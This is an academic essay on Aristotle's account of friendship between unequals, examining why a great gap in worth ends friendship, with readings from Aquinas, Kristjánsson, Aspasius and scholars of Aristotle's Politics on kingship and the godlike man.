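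Aristotle's argument makes sense if he accepts this reasoning about ratios and concludes that proportion is not enough. In full, it would run as follows:

1. Friends must be equal in some way.
2. Unequal people can become equal by worth if affection follows merit.
3. In principle they could do this however far apart they were.
4. Yet people who are very far apart are not friends and do not claim to be.
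5. So equality by worth is not enough for friendship, which also needs some degree of equality by quantity.
6. By contrast, people can divide things justly according to worth however much their merits differ.
7. So equality by quantity comes first in friendship, and equality by worth comes first in justice.

Aristotle states the first, second, fourth and seventh steps. The others are a reconstruction, but he needs something like them to get from the fourth step to the seventh. He offers the fourth as an observation his listeners will recognize, so Aquinas calls it an "indication" of the order of the equalities. Smoke indicates fire in the same sense, although the fire causes the smoke. People can see that friendship ends across a great gap and can infer from this that friends need more than proportion.

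The argument leaves open what friends must have in similar amounts. It could be affection for each other, or it could be virtue, wealth and other goods. The second is more likely, since Aristotle's evidence is a gap in virtue, vice or resources, and he does not mention a gap in affection. He cannot mean that friends must have exactly the same amount, because he has just counted fathers and sons as friends. They need to be close enough for proportional affection to compensate for the difference.

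The third step also provides a test for any account of why a great gap ends friendship. If the gap ended friendship only because people far apart could not keep their affection in proportion, Aristotle's evidence would show that proportion is sometimes impossible, but not that friends need something besides proportion. A good explanation should therefore show why there is no friendship even when affection is in proportion.

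### When the return shrinks to almost nothing

One explanation adds to the arithmetic a limit on how much anyone can love. Aristotle makes no such calculation, so these figures are a reconstruction. Suppose that a person can feel at most 100 units of affection, that anything below 1 unit is too faint to count as a friend's goodwill, and that the inferior friend always gives the full 100.

| Superior's worth compared with inferior's | Affection the inferior gives | Affection the superior gives in proportion |
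|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 to 1 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 to 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 100 | 0.1 |

If a person can feel at most 100 units of affection and friendship requires at least 1 from each side, a friendship could survive a gap in worth of at most 100 to 1. At 1,000 to 1, it fails whether the superior gives too little affection or enough. If he gives 0.1 units and the inferior gives 100, the proportion holds, but the superior no longer wishes the other well in any sense that matters, and Aristotle's definition of friendship requires goodwill on both sides. If the superior gives 1 unit, the inferior ought to give 1,000, which is ten times what he can feel.

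This explanation has some support in the text. Someone literally worthy of nothing would deserve no affection, whatever he gave. The explanation also passes the test above in the case where the superior gives 0.1 units, because the friendship fails even though the proportion is exact.

In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.14, Aristotle says that friendship requires people to do only what they can. An inferior who owed 1,000 units but could give only 100 would have done his part by giving 100, so his shortfall would be no reason to end the friendship. This counts against the view that a great distance ends friendship because the inferior cannot repay what he owes.

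The superior need not reduce his affection to the level that the ratio prescribes. A father often loves his son more than proportion requires, and though this may break the rule, nobody would say that it ends their friendship. On Arum's reading of the *Eudemian Ethics*, the inferior owes the superior love and the superior owes none in return, yet Aristotle still calls the relationship a friendship in a derivative sense. So Aristotle did not always think that a very small return rules out friendship.

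The explanation is also hard to apply to vice, which does not fit into a ratio of merits. It describes a real consequence of the proportional rule and may be part of why a great gap matters, but it is probably not what Aristotle mainly had in mind.

### A life they cannot share

Another explanation starts from Aristotle's claim that nothing is so characteristic of friends as living together. Its best support is in IX.3, where he asks what should happen when one friend becomes far better than the other. He thinks they cannot remain friends, and says this is clearest when the distance is great, as it can be between childhood friends. If one still has a child's mind and the other has become a capable man, they approve of and enjoy different things, so they cannot live together.

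In both IX.3 and VIII.7, Aristotle describes a great distance in virtue, and his nouns for distance, *diastasis* and *diastēma*, are closely related. In both he also allows for a gap that opens between people who are already friends. Since he gives a reason in IX.3 but not in VIII.7, it is natural to use IX.3 to explain VIII.7.

Aquinas uses the same idea in discussing Aristotle's example of the gods. He takes these gods to be "separated substances", beings without bodies, which Aristotle calls gods in the pagan manner. He says these beings surpass humans so far that they do not keep up friendship with them "so as to converse and live with them".

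A shared life matters much less in friendships of utility. A rich man and a poor man who trade favours from opposite ends of a city have no shared life to lose. Yet Aristotle includes resources among the gaps that end friendship, and wealth matters most to friends of this sort. He also says in VIII.8 that such friendships arise especially between opposites, such as a poor man and a rich one, or an ignorant man and a learned one.

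Aristotle also says in VIII.5 that friends "separated" by place remain friends, at least for a time. In VIII.7 he uses the same verb, *chōrizein*, for a person whose worth puts him as far away as a god, and that friendship does not survive. If the only problem were that the two could not spend time together, one would expect a great distance in worth to suspend the friendship, as a journey does.

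A defender of this explanation can reply that absent friends would enjoy each other's company if they met. The man and his childish friend would not enjoy it even when together, because they no longer care about the same things. This is a good reply for friendships of character and pleasure, but a great disparity must end friendships of utility for a different reason.

### Nothing in common

In VIII.11 Aristotle gives a different kind of reason, saying that where ruler and ruled have nothing in common, they have no friendship because they have no justice either. He compares them to a craftsman and his tool, the soul and the body, and a master and his slave. A carpenter benefits his saw by keeping it sharp, but he does so for the sake of his own work. Aristotle calls a slave "a living tool" and a tool "a lifeless slave", and says that people cannot be friends with a horse or an ox, or with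 a slave considered simply as a slave.

If people who are far enough apart in worth have nothing in common, this would also explain why their friendship ends. Arum connects the two ideas, arguing that tyrants cannot befriend their subjects because the two are extremely unequal, whereas friendship rests on equality by quantity. The *Politics* offers some support, since Aristotle describes natural slaves there as differing from other people as much as the body differs from the soul, or a beast from a human being.

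In VIII.11, however, friendship between ruler and subjects seems to depend on whose advantage the ruler serves, not on how far he stands above them. Aristotle says there that a good king has a friendship with his subjects because he looks after them as a shepherd looks after his sheep. Such a king surpasses his subjects in every good, so he is at least as far above them as a tyrant is. But a tyrant rules for his own advantage, and he has nothing in common with his subjects because he uses them, whatever the gap in merit between them.

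Aristotle says that a master cannot be friends with a slave as a slave, but can be friends with him as a human being, because some sort of justice seems possible with anyone who can live under a common law or enter into an agreement. By this standard, a peasant has something in common with a king, and a fool with a wise man. Yet in VIII.7 Aristotle says that these people do not claim each other's friendship. Having nothing in common could therefore explain at most the case of the gods.

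Scholars disagree about how much Aristotle concedes with this qualification. C. D. C. Reeve, in the notes to his translation of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, distinguishes people who are slaves by law, such as prisoners of war, from the "natural slaves" of the *Politics*, who supposedly cannot deliberate for themselves. He thinks that a master can have at most a very slight friendship with a natural slave, and that a slave by law can be friends with other people but not with his master, who wrongs him by keeping him enslaved. Arum points out that Aristotle speaks in the *Politics* of mutual friendship between masters and natural slaves, and thinks that Aristotle had to abandon this view in VIII.11. Few readers now would defend the theory of natural slavery. But on either scholar's view, the slave's supposed incapacity or the master's injustice rules out friendship between them, and neither obstacle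 exists between a commoner and a king.

According to VIII.11, parties with nothing in common have neither friendship nor justice, so having nothing in common does not explain the contrast Aristotle draws between the two in VIII.7. There he says that equality in proportion to worth comes first in justice, while equality in quantity comes first in friendship. A great distance shows this difference only if people can still divide things justly across a gap that ends friendship.

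A milder version is more plausible. Aristotle says in VIII.9 that people are friends to the extent that they have things in common, so friendship might weaken steadily as the distance between two people grows and they share less. This version doesn't specify what they must share. If they must share activities and tastes, the explanation is the same as the one about a shared life. If they must have a similar standing, the explanation is close to the one Aquinas proposes.

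### Equality as a starting point

Aquinas explains why a great distance ends friendship by contrasting friendship with justice. Friendship, he says, is a union or association of friends, and widely separated people "must approach equality" before they can form one. The purpose of justice is to make unequal things equal, and its work is done when they are. He concludes that equality is "the goal of justice and the starting point of friendship".

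The partners in the fund of a hundred minas illustrate Aristotle's point. Their contributions are very unequal, but they can still divide the profit justly, and could do so just as easily if the gap were ten times as great. Dividing the profit would not make them friends, however. To become friends, they would already have to be near enough in worth to associate on those terms, and only then could the lesser man make up the remaining difference with greater affection.

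This explanation fits VIII.7 better than the other three. It accounts for the order of the two equalities in both justice and friendship. It applies to every gap on Aristotle's list, including vice, because it depends on how far apart the two people are, not on whether their merits form a ratio. It also passes the test set by the third step of the argument, since two people with worths of 1,000 and 1 could keep their affections in exact proportion and still not be friends, because they would lack the equality that friendship needs at the start.

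This distance also explains why inferiors do not complain. A friend can complain when he gets less than his share because friendship entitles him to one, but someone too far below another person in worth to become his friend has no share to claim.

Aristotle says in VIII.8 that unequals can become equal by loving. This is an obvious objection to the view that friendship requires equality beforehand, since it makes equality a result of the friendship. Aquinas's wording partly meets the objection, because he says only that friends must *approach* equality, and affection can then make up the remaining difference. This wording does not specify how near they must be, but Aristotle himself says that there is no exact limit.

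A more serious weakness is that Aquinas hardly explains why people who are far apart cannot form a union. The explanation from a shared life can supply a reason for friendships of character and pleasure, since people at very different levels do not enjoy the same things. In friendships of utility, each person must have something the other wants. A poor man can be useful to a rich one, but if the difference in resources is large enough, he may have nothing to offer that the rich man could not easily get without him. Aristotle does not set out these reasons in VIII.7, but they follow from what he says about each kind of friendship, and they make Aquinas's general condition more than a restatement of the fact it is meant to explain.

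Parents and small children are the hardest case for this view. Few people are further apart in virtue and understanding, yet Aristotle names father and son first among the friendships of superiority. Part of the answer is in VIII.12, where he says parents love their children from birth, but children come to love their parents only after some time, when they have gained understanding or perception. Before then only the parents feel goodwill, which by his definition is not yet friendship. But a child of five can love his father while still being far below him in almost every respect. Either friendship can begin despite a good deal of inequality, or being a parent's own child makes up for some of it.

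## Where the limit falls

Aristotle ends the passage on distance by saying that there is no precise definition of how far apart two people can be and still be friends (1159a3–5). A friendship survives the loss of many things, but it ends when one party is as remote as a god.

Aristotle does not say what the "many things" are. Aquinas, in *Friendship*, takes them to be qualities that one friend has and the other lacks, so a man can fall short of his friend in many respects and still be his friend. The word for "definition", *horismos*, comes from *horos*, a boundary or boundary stone. Here it still partly means a boundary, since Aristotle is asking how far friendship extends.

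Aristotle uses the god only as an example of a superiority too great for friendship. The limit apparently falls some way short of that, since he has just said that people of no account do not expect to be friends with kings or with the best and wisest men. It lies beyond a father's superiority to his son, since fathers and sons can be friends.

### An inexact limit

The plainest reading is that friendship has a vague boundary, with clear cases on either side and doubtful ones in between. Aristotle describes another limit this way in IX.10, where he asks how many friends a person should have and compares friends with citizens. He says that ten people are too few to make a city and a hundred thousand too many, and that the right number is perhaps anything between certain limits rather than a single figure.

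Vague boundaries give rise to a well-known puzzle about heaps. Eubulides, a philosopher of Aristotle's time, was probably the first to use it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that ten thousand grains do not make a heap either.

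Aristotle holds that friends can differ a great deal, but that humans and gods differ too much to be friends. He must therefore accept that at some point a slightly wider gap ends a friendship, even though he cannot say where. Otherwise, the gap between two equal friends could widen little by little until it was as great as the gap between a human and a god, and they could still be friends. Aristotle does not discuss this argument, though he accepts the wide differences between friends that make it tempting.

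The limit probably also differs between kinds of friendship. An ignorant man and a learned one can be friends of utility, but if they wanted a friendship of character, the difference in learning might leave them with little to talk about. Aristotle does not mention the kinds of friendship in the passage on distance, so this is unlikely to be his main reason for saying that the limit has no exact definition. But it follows from the rest of his account, and it means that no single limit could be right for everyone.

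Aristotle often warns that ethics is inexact, though not always for the same reason. In I.3 his reason is that statements about what is good hold only for the most part, since wealth has ruined some people and courage has killed others. This does not fit the distance passage well, because he does not mean that a great gap usually ends friendship but sometimes does not.

His discussion of blame in II.9 is a much closer parallel. People blame someone who gets far too angry, but not someone who gets slightly too angry, and Aristotle says it is not easy to determine by reasoning how far a person must go to deserve blame. The answer depends on the particular facts and must be judged by perception. His verb for "determine", *aphorizein*, is related to *horismos*, and in both passages he asks "up to what point" something holds.

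On this view, we judge whether two people are too far apart by looking at those two people. Aristotle gives similar advice in IX.2, where he asks whom a man should help first when he owes something to several people. In the translation printed with *Properties of Friendship*, Aquinas's commentary on Book IX, Aristotle says we should not avoid the decision "but make it as best we can". Aquinas explains that we can easily choose between two relatives by helping the closer one, or between two wise men by helping the wiser, but that choosing between a wise man and a near relative is harder. Distances in worth raise the same difficulty, because when one man is clearly richer and the other clearly more virtuous, nobody can combine the two differences into a single distance.

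Clear cases keep Aristotle's claim that a great gap ends friendship from being empty, because they limit which pairs he can count as friends. If two people are too far apart in virtue for a certain kind of friendship, then, other things being equal, so are any two who are further apart. His contrast between friendship and justice does not depend on exactly where the limit falls, because it requires only that some gap be too great, such as the gap between humans and gods.

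The claim cannot settle the cases in the middle. A gifted student cannot use it to work out whether her teacher is too far above her to be a friend, even if she knows that the limit is vague. She would need some sign other than distance, and Aristotle describes one in IX.3.

### The friend who stays a child

In IX.3 (1165a36–b36), Aristotle asks whether people should end a friendship when one of them has changed. He repeats that friends of utility and pleasure part once the advantage is gone, a remark O'Hagan (2024) finds in four places in Books VIII and IX. Such friendships can end without any great gap in worth, since a merchant who gives up trading may be no worse a man than his former customers.

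Aristotle allows one complaint here, against a man who loves another for profit or pleasure but pretends to love him for his character. The victim has more reason to accuse him than to accuse a counterfeiter, because the fraud concerns something more valuable than money. But someone who merely imagined that he was loved for his character, when the other man did nothing to encourage the idea, has only himself to blame.

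Aristotle next considers a man who was befriended because he was good and then becomes plainly bad. Aristotle says that his friend cannot go on loving him, since only what is good is lovable, and should not, since nobody should love what is bad or become like a bad man. But the friend should not always break with him at once. If the man can still reform, the friend has more reason to help him recover his character than he would have to help him recover his property. The friend should give him up only if he is incurable, and there is nothing odd in doing so, because he did not befriend a man of this sort.

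In the last case, one of two childhood friends remains a child in mind while the other becomes a far better man. Neither turns bad, but Aristotle thinks they can no longer be friends because their tastes have diverged. He adds that they no longer agree even in their feelings about each other.

The test here is whether two people approve of and enjoy the same things, which is much easier to judge than their comparative worth. The student can ask whether she and her teacher care about the same questions and like spending an afternoon on them, and she may find that they do although the teacher knows far more. Two people can pass this test when one is clearly the better, so it allows friendships of superiority.

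People who differ greatly in virtue will usually fail this test. Aristotle says in II.3 that virtue has to do with pleasures and pains, and that a good upbringing teaches people to enjoy and dislike the right things. A man who becomes much more virtuous therefore comes to enjoy different things. If his old friend still likes gossip and practical jokes, their evenings together will bore one of them. The test matters little to friends of utility, who need not have the same tastes.

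Parents and young children also enjoy different things, yet Aristotle still counts them as friends, so a difference in tastes does not always rule out friendship. A father never relied on his son sharing his tastes, whereas the two childhood friends did, and had little else to keep them together. This is further evidence that some friendships can survive a greater disparity than others.

Shared enjoyment, like distance, is a matter of degree, so the test does not set an exact limit. Old friends may still enjoy the same music but disagree about nearly everything else. When they are in doubt about the friendship, they can look at whether they enjoy the same things.

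### What a former friend is owed

Aristotle then asks whether someone should treat a former friend as though they had never been friends. He answers that one should remember the old intimacy. Just as we think we ought to do more for friends than for strangers, we owe something to past friends because of the friendship, unless it ended because of extreme wickedness. Aquinas adds that in that case a man should show his former friend no signs of friendship.

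The childish friend has done nothing wicked, so the exception does not apply to him, and the better man still owes him something after the gap between them has ended their friendship. Aristotle does not say how much. Presumably the better man should help him in trouble sooner than he would help a stranger, and speak of him kindly, but need not spend his days with him. In IX.4 Aristotle mentions friends who have quarrelled but still wish each other to live, for the other's own sake. The better man could easily keep this kind of goodwill, since it does not require a shared life.

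### Do friendships fade sooner?

Kristjánsson thinks Aristotle makes complete friendships far too durable, and sees no good reason to accept that only a radical departure from virtue can upset one. He argues that such friends must share some sensibilities, and that they gradually lose interest in each other if they stop pursuing similar virtues in similar circumstances. He expects this to happen in many cases long before either friend becomes incurably bad.

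Kristjánsson (2020), in *Learning from Friends and Terminating Friendships*, explains this by holding that the underlying purpose of complete friendship is moral education, and that friends drift apart when they have nothing more to teach each other. A friend who becomes "too good" is then as great an obstacle as one who becomes "too bad". His example is from Meg Wolitzer's novel *The Interestings*, in which Jules and Ethan meet as teenagers at a summer camp. Ethan becomes a hugely successful artist and gives to good causes on a grand scale, while Jules becomes a therapist of modest means and looks after her depressed husband. She can no longer identify with Ethan, learn from him or advise him. Kristjánsson says this reason for losing a friend is the opposite of the one Aristotle emphasized.

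Yet Aristotle does discuss the friend who improves, and he is stricter about this case than Kristjánsson acknowledges. In the earlier article, Kristjánsson applies the advice not to break off a friendship at once whether the friend becomes vicious or godlike in virtue. In IX.3 Aristotle gives this advice only about the friend who turns bad, because that friend may still reform. He does not recommend waiting when one friend has far outgrown the other, because he thinks the friendship is already impossible.

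Aristotle's term "incurable" also bears on a narrower question than Kristjánsson's. Aristotle uses it to say when a good man may stop trying to rescue his friend, and the man may have stopped enjoying the friend's company well before that. In IX.3 Aristotle separates loving a bad man, which he calls impossible, from helping him, which he recommends for as long as there is hope. Kristjánsson could reply that Aristotle does not separate how wise people end friendships from how they ought to end them, but that would not remove the distinction between loving and helping.

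In VIII.7 Aristotle says that a great gap is enough to end a friendship, not that only a great gap can, so his claim is consistent with friendships often ending for smaller reasons. When he says in IX.3 that the impossibility of staying friends is clearest at a great distance, he implies that it can also hold, less clearly, at a smaller one. His test predicts some of the fading that Kristjánsson describes, because friends can come to enjoy different things without either becoming much better than the other.

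The test does not support the claim about education, however. Two old friends may have nothing left to teach each other but still approve of and enjoy the same things, and according to IX.3 they can remain friends. Ethan and Jules are also a doubtful example, because they stay friends in the novel. Kristjánsson acknowledges this and has to imagine an ending in which they do not. The gap in virtue between them may also be smaller than he thinks. Aristotle says in IV.1 that generosity depends on the giver's character and means, not on the size of the gift, so someone who gives less may be more generous if she has less to give. By that standard, Jules may be as generous as Ethan, with money the main difference between them.

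Kristjánsson also cites research on how friendships end. Only about half of adolescents' best friendships remain stable over a school year, and about 84 percent of teenage girls report that at least one best friendship has ended or become less close. He concedes that these results may apply mainly to people younger than those Aristotle had in mind. The findings fit quite well with Aristotle's view that the young make friends for pleasure and that their pleasures soon change.

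Aristotle thinks that complete friendships between adults last as long as both friends are good. Kristjánsson, drawing partly on his own experience, thinks that many do not. A defender of Aristotle can answer that friends who drifted apart never had a complete friendship. O'Hagan gives this answer some support by arguing that people may aim at a complete friendship, achieve only one of utility or pleasure, and not know it. But if every friendship that fades counts as a lesser kind, no evidence could show that Aristotle was wrong about the complete kind. It is more reasonable to accept that some good people drift apart, and that Aristotle overstated how long their friendships last.

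## Kings, and people of outstanding virtue or wisdom

Aristotle gives three examples of distance in VIII.7. The first is the gods, but the other two are between humans. People far beneath kings do not claim their friendship, and people worthy of nothing do not claim the friendship of "the best or the wisest". The childhood friends who grow apart in IX.3 are also both human. Members of the same species can therefore be too far apart for friendship.

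Aristotle excludes only people "much inferior" to a king from being his friends, which leaves room for a general or a nobleman. In *Politics* III.16 he reports an argument against absolute monarchy that relies on kings having friends. One man cannot oversee everything, so kings share power with people who are friendly to them and to their rule, and so gain many eyes, ears, hands and feet. But a friend is someone equal and alike, so a king who thinks his friends should rule with him must think that people equal to him and like him should rule. On this argument, the king's friends are the subjects closest to him in standing.

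The phrase about the best and the wisest excludes fewer people, since few are worthy of nothing at all. In IV.3 Aristotle says that the great-souled man, who deserves the greatest honours and knows it, cannot live at anyone's beck and call except a friend's, so a man of outstanding virtue can still have friends.

By "the wisest" Aristotle probably means people who have *sophia*, which he defines in VI.7 as knowledge of the highest things. His examples there are the early philosophers Anaxagoras and Thales. People called them wise but not sensible, because they did not know what was good for themselves. A farmer with sound judgement could be much less wise than Thales but better at running a household, so he would not be worthy of nothing. Nor would a student of philosophy, who takes part in the same activity as his teacher even though he cannot match him. In IX.1 Aristotle says that no money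 can measure what such students owe their teacher and no honour can balance it, but that it is perhaps enough if they give what they can.

Someone who is inferior in one respect may therefore have an advantage in another. Aristotle raises the question of whether the advantage can make up for the inferiority in VIII.6, in a sentence that commentators have read in opposite ways.

### A good man and a more powerful one

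Aristotle observes in VIII.6 that people in power have separate friends for usefulness and for pleasure. They want witty companions for amusement and clever ones to do their bidding, and they seldom find both qualities in one man. Aristotle may have known this at first hand, since his father was physician to King Amyntas III of Macedon. In *Friendship*, Aquinas compares the witty friends to comedians and describes the clever ones as shrewd at carrying out any order, good or bad.

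This seems to overlook the good man. Aristotle has already said that the good man is both pleasant and useful, so a ruler could apparently have everything he wants in a single friend. Aristotle replies at 1158a33–36 that a good man does not become the friend of someone who surpasses him "unless he is also surpassed in virtue". Otherwise, the man who is surpassed does not reach proportional equality. Aristotle adds that such people are not very common. The Greek verb for "is surpassed" has no stated subject, so "he" in the quoted clause could be either man.

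Bartlett and Collins, in their *Nicomachean Ethics*, follow the reading of Aspasius (2006, translated by David Konstan), whose commentary on the *Ethics*, from the mid-second century AD, is the oldest surviving Greek commentary on any work of Aristotle's. On this reading, which they call the generally accepted one, the powerful man must be the one surpassed in virtue. The ruler's greater power and the good man's greater virtue then offset each other. If the ruler has four times the good man's power, and the good man has four times the ruler's virtue, then under the rule that affection should be proportional to worth, each could claim four times as much affection as he gives. The two claims cancel, so the men can love each other equally.

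In a note, Bartlett and Collins give the rival reading, which they attribute to more recent commentators. On this reading, the ruler must surpass the good man in virtue as well as in power. Saint-Andre (2024) reads the sentence this way in *Walking with Aristotle*, taking it to mean that a good person is not inclined to befriend a ruler unless the ruler is also the better man.

A good man can be a ruler's friend only if the ruler surpasses him in goodness as well as power. An inferior is supposed to love more than he is loved, and a good man loves people above all for their goodness. He can therefore sincerely give the larger share of affection to a ruler who is also the better man. If the ruler is superior only in power, the good man has no reason to love him more than he is loved in return, and may think that he should receive the larger share himself.

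The wording favours the rival construction. The good man is the subject of the previous clause, and the participle "being surpassed" in the next sentence also describes him. "Also in virtue" most naturally adds virtue to the power already mentioned. This reading also makes sense of the remark that such people are not common, because few rulers are better than a good man.

That remark is harder to explain on Aspasius's construction. If a ruler needed only to be inferior in virtue, good men would often be friends with rulers, since many rulers are worse than good men. Yet Aristotle is explaining why such friendships are rare. Bartlett and Collins take him to mean that rulers do not usually become friends of this sort, which leaves the reason unstated.

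Aquinas's reason is that powerful men usually think themselves better in proportion to their power and wealth. The good man defers to the ruler as the more powerful, and the ruler ought to defer to him as the better, but few rulers do. Yet Aquinas does not simply adopt Aspasius's construction. In the translation of Aristotle printed with his commentary, the good man surpasses the ruler, while in the commentary itself the ruler has to surpass the good man. On this account, a ruler can become a good man's friend either by excelling in virtue or by deferring to those who do, but Aquinas ends by saying that we seldom find powerful men who do either.

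The context gives Aspasius some support, though probably not enough to outweigh the wording. In VIII.6 Aristotle discusses friendships that involve equality, including those in which people trade pleasure for benefit, and he turns to friendships of superiority only in VIII.7. A ruler who traded power for virtue fits the discussion in VIII.6, whereas one who was superior in both would belong in VIII.7.

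The choice affects how one measures the distance between two people. If Aspasius is right, a wide gap in power need not end a friendship when the weaker man has a comparable advantage in virtue, so a poor philosopher could be a king's friend. One would then measure the distance by weighing each man's advantages against the other's and seeing what difference remains.

On the rival reading, a good man can befriend someone who is above him in both power and virtue, but not someone who is above him in power alone. The man with more advantages is then easier to befriend, so the distance between two men cannot be just one's advantages minus the other's. It also depends on whether the superior's advantages are ones the inferior can honestly love.

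Offsetting power with virtue also requires some way of comparing them, and in *Politics* III.12 Aristotle denies that every good can be compared with every other. He argues that if one man's advantage in height could exceed another's advantage in virtue, then some amount of height would equal some amount of virtue, and all goods would be commensurable, which he thinks is absurd. He holds that the best flute should go to the best flute player, even if others surpass him in birth and beauty by more than he surpasses them in playing.

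A defender of Aspasius could point out that people exchange unlike things all the time. In IX.1 Aristotle says that a shoemaker gets a fair return for his shoes, and a weaver for his cloth, because money gives them a common measure. Money cannot measure virtue against power, but Aquinas's idea of mutual deference does not require a common measure, because each man gives way to the other in the respect in which the other is superior.

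### The king as benefactor and shepherd

Aristotle views kings more favorably in VIII.10 and VIII.11, where he compares forms of government with relationships in a household. He says kingship is the best form of government and tyranny the worst. A true king is self-sufficient and superior in every good, and because he needs nothing, he looks to the benefit of his subjects. A king without these qualities would be king only by lot.

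Lockwood (2006), in *The Best Regime of Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, points out that this shows only that kingship is better than tyranny, not that it is better than aristocracy, whose rulers also aim at the common good. Aristotle adds that tyranny is the worst because the opposite of the best is the worst. Lockwood thinks Aristotle means this to support ranking kingship first, although as stated it assumes that kingship is best. Whether or not that argument works, Aristotle's remark about need explains how the king can wish his subjects well. A ruler who wanted his subjects' money would be tempted to govern for the sake of it, but the king's great superiority removes that temptation.

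In VIII.11 Aristotle says that a king's friendship with his subjects consists in "superiority in granting benefactions". The king cares for his subjects so that they do well, as a shepherd cares for his sheep, and Aristotle cites Homer's description of Agamemnon as "shepherd of the people". Aristotle says a father's friendship with his children is of the same kind, though a father's benefits are greater. Both king and father rule by nature. What is just between a king and his subjects depends on merit, so each side gets something different.

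The comparison with a shepherd shows only the king's side of the friendship. Sheep do not wish their shepherd well, and a few lines later Aristotle denies that anyone can be friends with a horse or an ox. The comparison with a father is better, since children come to love their fathers. It also suggests that subjects can give honour to a king who needs nothing, because Aristotle says that parents are honoured for the benefits they give. In V.6 he says that a just ruler works for others and should be rewarded with honour and privilege, and that those who are not satisfied with this become tyrants.

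Aristotle says in VIII.7 that people far beneath a king do not claim to be his friends, but in VIII.11 he says that a good king has a friendship with his subjects. These claims seem to conflict, since a good king surpasses his subjects in every good and most of them must therefore be far beneath him. Aristotle cannot have changed his mind between the two chapters, because he lists ruler and ruled among the friendships of superiority at the start of VIII.7.

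The two statements are compatible if the king's office brings a kind of friendship that falls short of companionship. A shoemaker in a well-governed kingdom benefits from the king's care, honours him and wishes him a long life. He has this tie because he is a subject, even if the two have never met. But he does not expect to dine with the king or be his confidant, and in VIII.7 Aristotle may mean only that such people do not put themselves forward as friends in this closer sense. This solution depends on a distinction between having a friendship with someone and being his friend, which Aristotle draws explicitly only in the *Eudemian Ethics*.

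A remark in IX.10 supports this solution. Aristotle says that people who have many friends and greet everyone as an intimate seem to be friends to nobody, except in the way that fellow citizens are. He thus recognizes a tie between fellow citizens that does not require them to spend their days together. A king with ten thousand subjects could not spend his days with them all even if they were his equals.

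"Civic friendship" is a loose name for this tie, however. According to Arum, the model case of friendship between citizens in the *Eudemian Ethics* rests on equality by quantity, which a king and a shoemaker lack. In VIII.11 Aristotle gives each good form of government its own kind of friendship. Citizens who rule in turn are friends as brothers are, and a king and his subjects are friends as a father and his sons are. The royal kind therefore depends on proportion, which may be why it can extend across a gap that companionship cannot.

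Friendship between a king and his subjects less clearly meets Aristotle's definition of friendship, which requires each party to know of the other's goodwill. Subjects can infer the king's goodwill from his laws and gifts. The king can know that his subjects are loyal as a body, but not what each of them feels. Aristotle does not seem troubled by this, since he also counts allied cities as friends.

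### A god among men

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle considers a man so superior that the ordinary arrangements of a city do not suit him. As Riesbeck explains in *Aristotle on Political Community*, this man is an exception to Aristotle's argument that many ordinary citizens may together judge better than a few excellent ones, just as a dinner to which many people contribute can be better than one that a single host provides. In III.13 Aristotle allows that one man's virtue and political ability may be so great that those of all the others are not comparable with his.

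Aristotle says such a man is no longer part of the city, and would suffer injustice if others treated him as an equal. He "is likely to be like a god among human beings". Laws are for people equal in birth and capacity. There is no law for him, because he is himself a law. Anyone who tried to legislate for him would get the answer the lions gave in a fable by Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates. When the hares made speeches demanding equality for all, the lions asked where their claws and teeth were.

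Democratic cities dealt with outstanding men through ostracism, a vote to banish someone for a fixed period. Aristotle mentions a story that the Argonauts left Heracles behind for a similar reason: their ship would not carry someone so much greater than the rest of the crew. He finds some justice in ostracism, and remarks that a chorus master will not admit a man who sings louder and more beautifully than everyone else.

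Aristotle thinks it would be wrong for the best city to banish a man for his virtue, and equally wrong for the citizens to rule him, which would be like claiming to rule Zeus. The remaining course is for everyone to obey him gladly as king for life. In *Politics* III.17 Aristotle adds that the citizens should not make him take turns at ruling and being ruled, because the man stands to them as a whole stands to a part.

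Scholars have long found this hard to reconcile with the rest of the *Politics*. Bielskis (2023), in *The Best Constitution for the Flourishing Lives*, argues that Aristotle's praise of monarchy is in tension with his definition of the city as an association of equals. Finlayson, in *Aristotle and William H. Riker*, reports that W. L. Newman and Richard Mulgan treat the man of supreme virtue as an empty hypothesis. Even if they are right, the hypothesis would show how Aristotle thought people should treat someone of such worth.

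Vander Waerdt, in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime*, takes the case seriously and argues that the godlike man's virtue differs in kind from everyone else's. His evidence is Aristotle's use of the word *symblētos*, "comparable", for things of the same kind. In the *Physics*, for instance, Aristotle says that we cannot ask which of a pen, a wine and a high note is sharpest, because "sharp" means something different in each case. If the godlike man's virtue is incomparable in this sense, the other citizens could never equal it by combining theirs.

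Vander Waerdt identifies this virtue with the heroic or divine virtue that Aristotle mentions in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.1. Aristotle's example there is Hector, whose father says in the *Iliad* that he seemed the child of a god, not of a mortal man. A man with heroic virtue does great deeds for others, which would explain why he is willing to spend his life governing. In Plato's *Republic*, by contrast, philosophers have to be compelled to rule because they would rather be studying. While the heroic king governs, his subjects have the leisure for music, poetry and thought. On this view, the godlike man of the *Politics* is also the self-sufficient benefactor of VIII.10 and VIII.11.

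On Riesbeck's account, the man's excellence surpasses that of all the others combined, and the test is whether he can run the city better than they can together. This comparison fits III.17, where Aristotle speaks of a man whose virtue exceeds everyone else's, since one thing can exceed another only if the two can be compared. It also explains why Aristotle mentions the virtue of "all the others" in III.13. There would be little reason to take everyone's virtue together if no amount of it could be compared with the man's.

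Aristotle may not have separated differences of degree from differences of kind as sharply as his interpreters do. In VII.1 he cites the saying that men become gods through an excess of virtue, in which a large enough difference of degree becomes a difference of kind. But he only reports the saying and does not explain how this could happen.

The two interpretations have different consequences for friendship. Suppose a city has a thousand citizens, each with a worth of 1, and one man with a worth of 1,001. He surpasses all of them together, as Riesbeck's reading requires, but the ratio of his worth to any one citizen's is still 1,001 to 1. Proportional affection is therefore possible in principle, and if he and a citizen cannot be friends, it is because the disparity is too great. If Vander Waerdt is right, there is no such ratio, and a citizen who wanted to love such a man in proportion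 to his worth could not say, even roughly, what the proportion was.

In VIII.7 Aristotle speaks of a great interval, which suggests that the two parties' worth lies on one scale. His argument does not require their worth to be incomparable. If it were, friendship would face a further obstacle, because proportional equality would be impossible as well as equality by quantity. The superior person could still benefit the others, and they could still be grateful.

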